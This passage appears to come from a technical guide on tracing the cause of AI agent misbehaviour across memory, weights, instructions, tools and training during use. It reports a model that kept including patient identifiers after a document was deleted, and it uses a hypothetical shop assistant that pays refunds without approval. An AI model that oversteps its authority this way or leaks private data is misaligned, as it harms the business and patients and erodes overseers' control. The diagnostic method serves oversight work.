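In the other three cases, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was deleted. The researchers attributed this to clinical vocabulary in the reports saved from earlier sessions, and to how the model responds to that vocabulary. Those reports were still in memory after the deletion, so the reports, the model, or both could have caused the behaviour.

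### When the behaviour survives an empty memory

Suppose the investigator clears everything the shop's assistant has stored, including notes derived from earlier notes, and the assistant still pays without asking. The cause must then be in the weights, the instructions or the surrounding software and tools. This doesn't show that the model already behaved this way when it was released, because Thursday's training changed the weights.

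The memory may even have started the habit. Wednesday's note influenced how the assistant dealt with customers on Thursday. If it paid some of them too readily and they thanked it, that night's training rewarded those replies, and the new weights could produce the same behaviour after the note is gone. Some developers want this kind of transfer. *Cortex* (2026) describes a method that takes a model whose performance improves when it reads a certain text and trains it until it keeps the improvement without the text. The same kind of transfer could also preserve a bad habit.

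The investigator can narrow the possibilities by keeping the memory empty and changing one thing at a time:

| What she runs, with an empty memory | If unapproved refunds continue | If they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's weights and Friday's instructions | The cause is outside the memory | The assistant needed something in its memory |
| Friday's weights and the original instructions | The changed instructions were not needed | The changed instructions were needed |
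| The released weights and the original instructions | The released model already does this | Something that changed after release was needed |

The last two rows test the effect of training during use. If refunds continue with Friday's weights but stop with the released ones, under the same instructions, that training made the difference. She would still have to trace the change to particular conversations, using the methods for weights described earlier. To test whether the note could have started the change, she can give it to the released model and see if the model begins to pay refunds without asking. If it doesn't, the note alone probably didn't produce the replies that Thursday's training rewarded.

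If refunds continue even in the last row, the original training becomes the most likely cause. But the original instructions are still in place, and an instruction to keep customers happy might be enough to cause the refunds, so she should also try the released model with plainer instructions.

The tools need the same treatment. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, re-runs failures while varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. Otherwise it could train a model to work around a broken tool. When it cannot isolate a cause, it records the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause. The shop's investigator may have to do the same if the vendor has overwritten the released weights, because she could then show that the habit is in Friday's weights but not when it got there.
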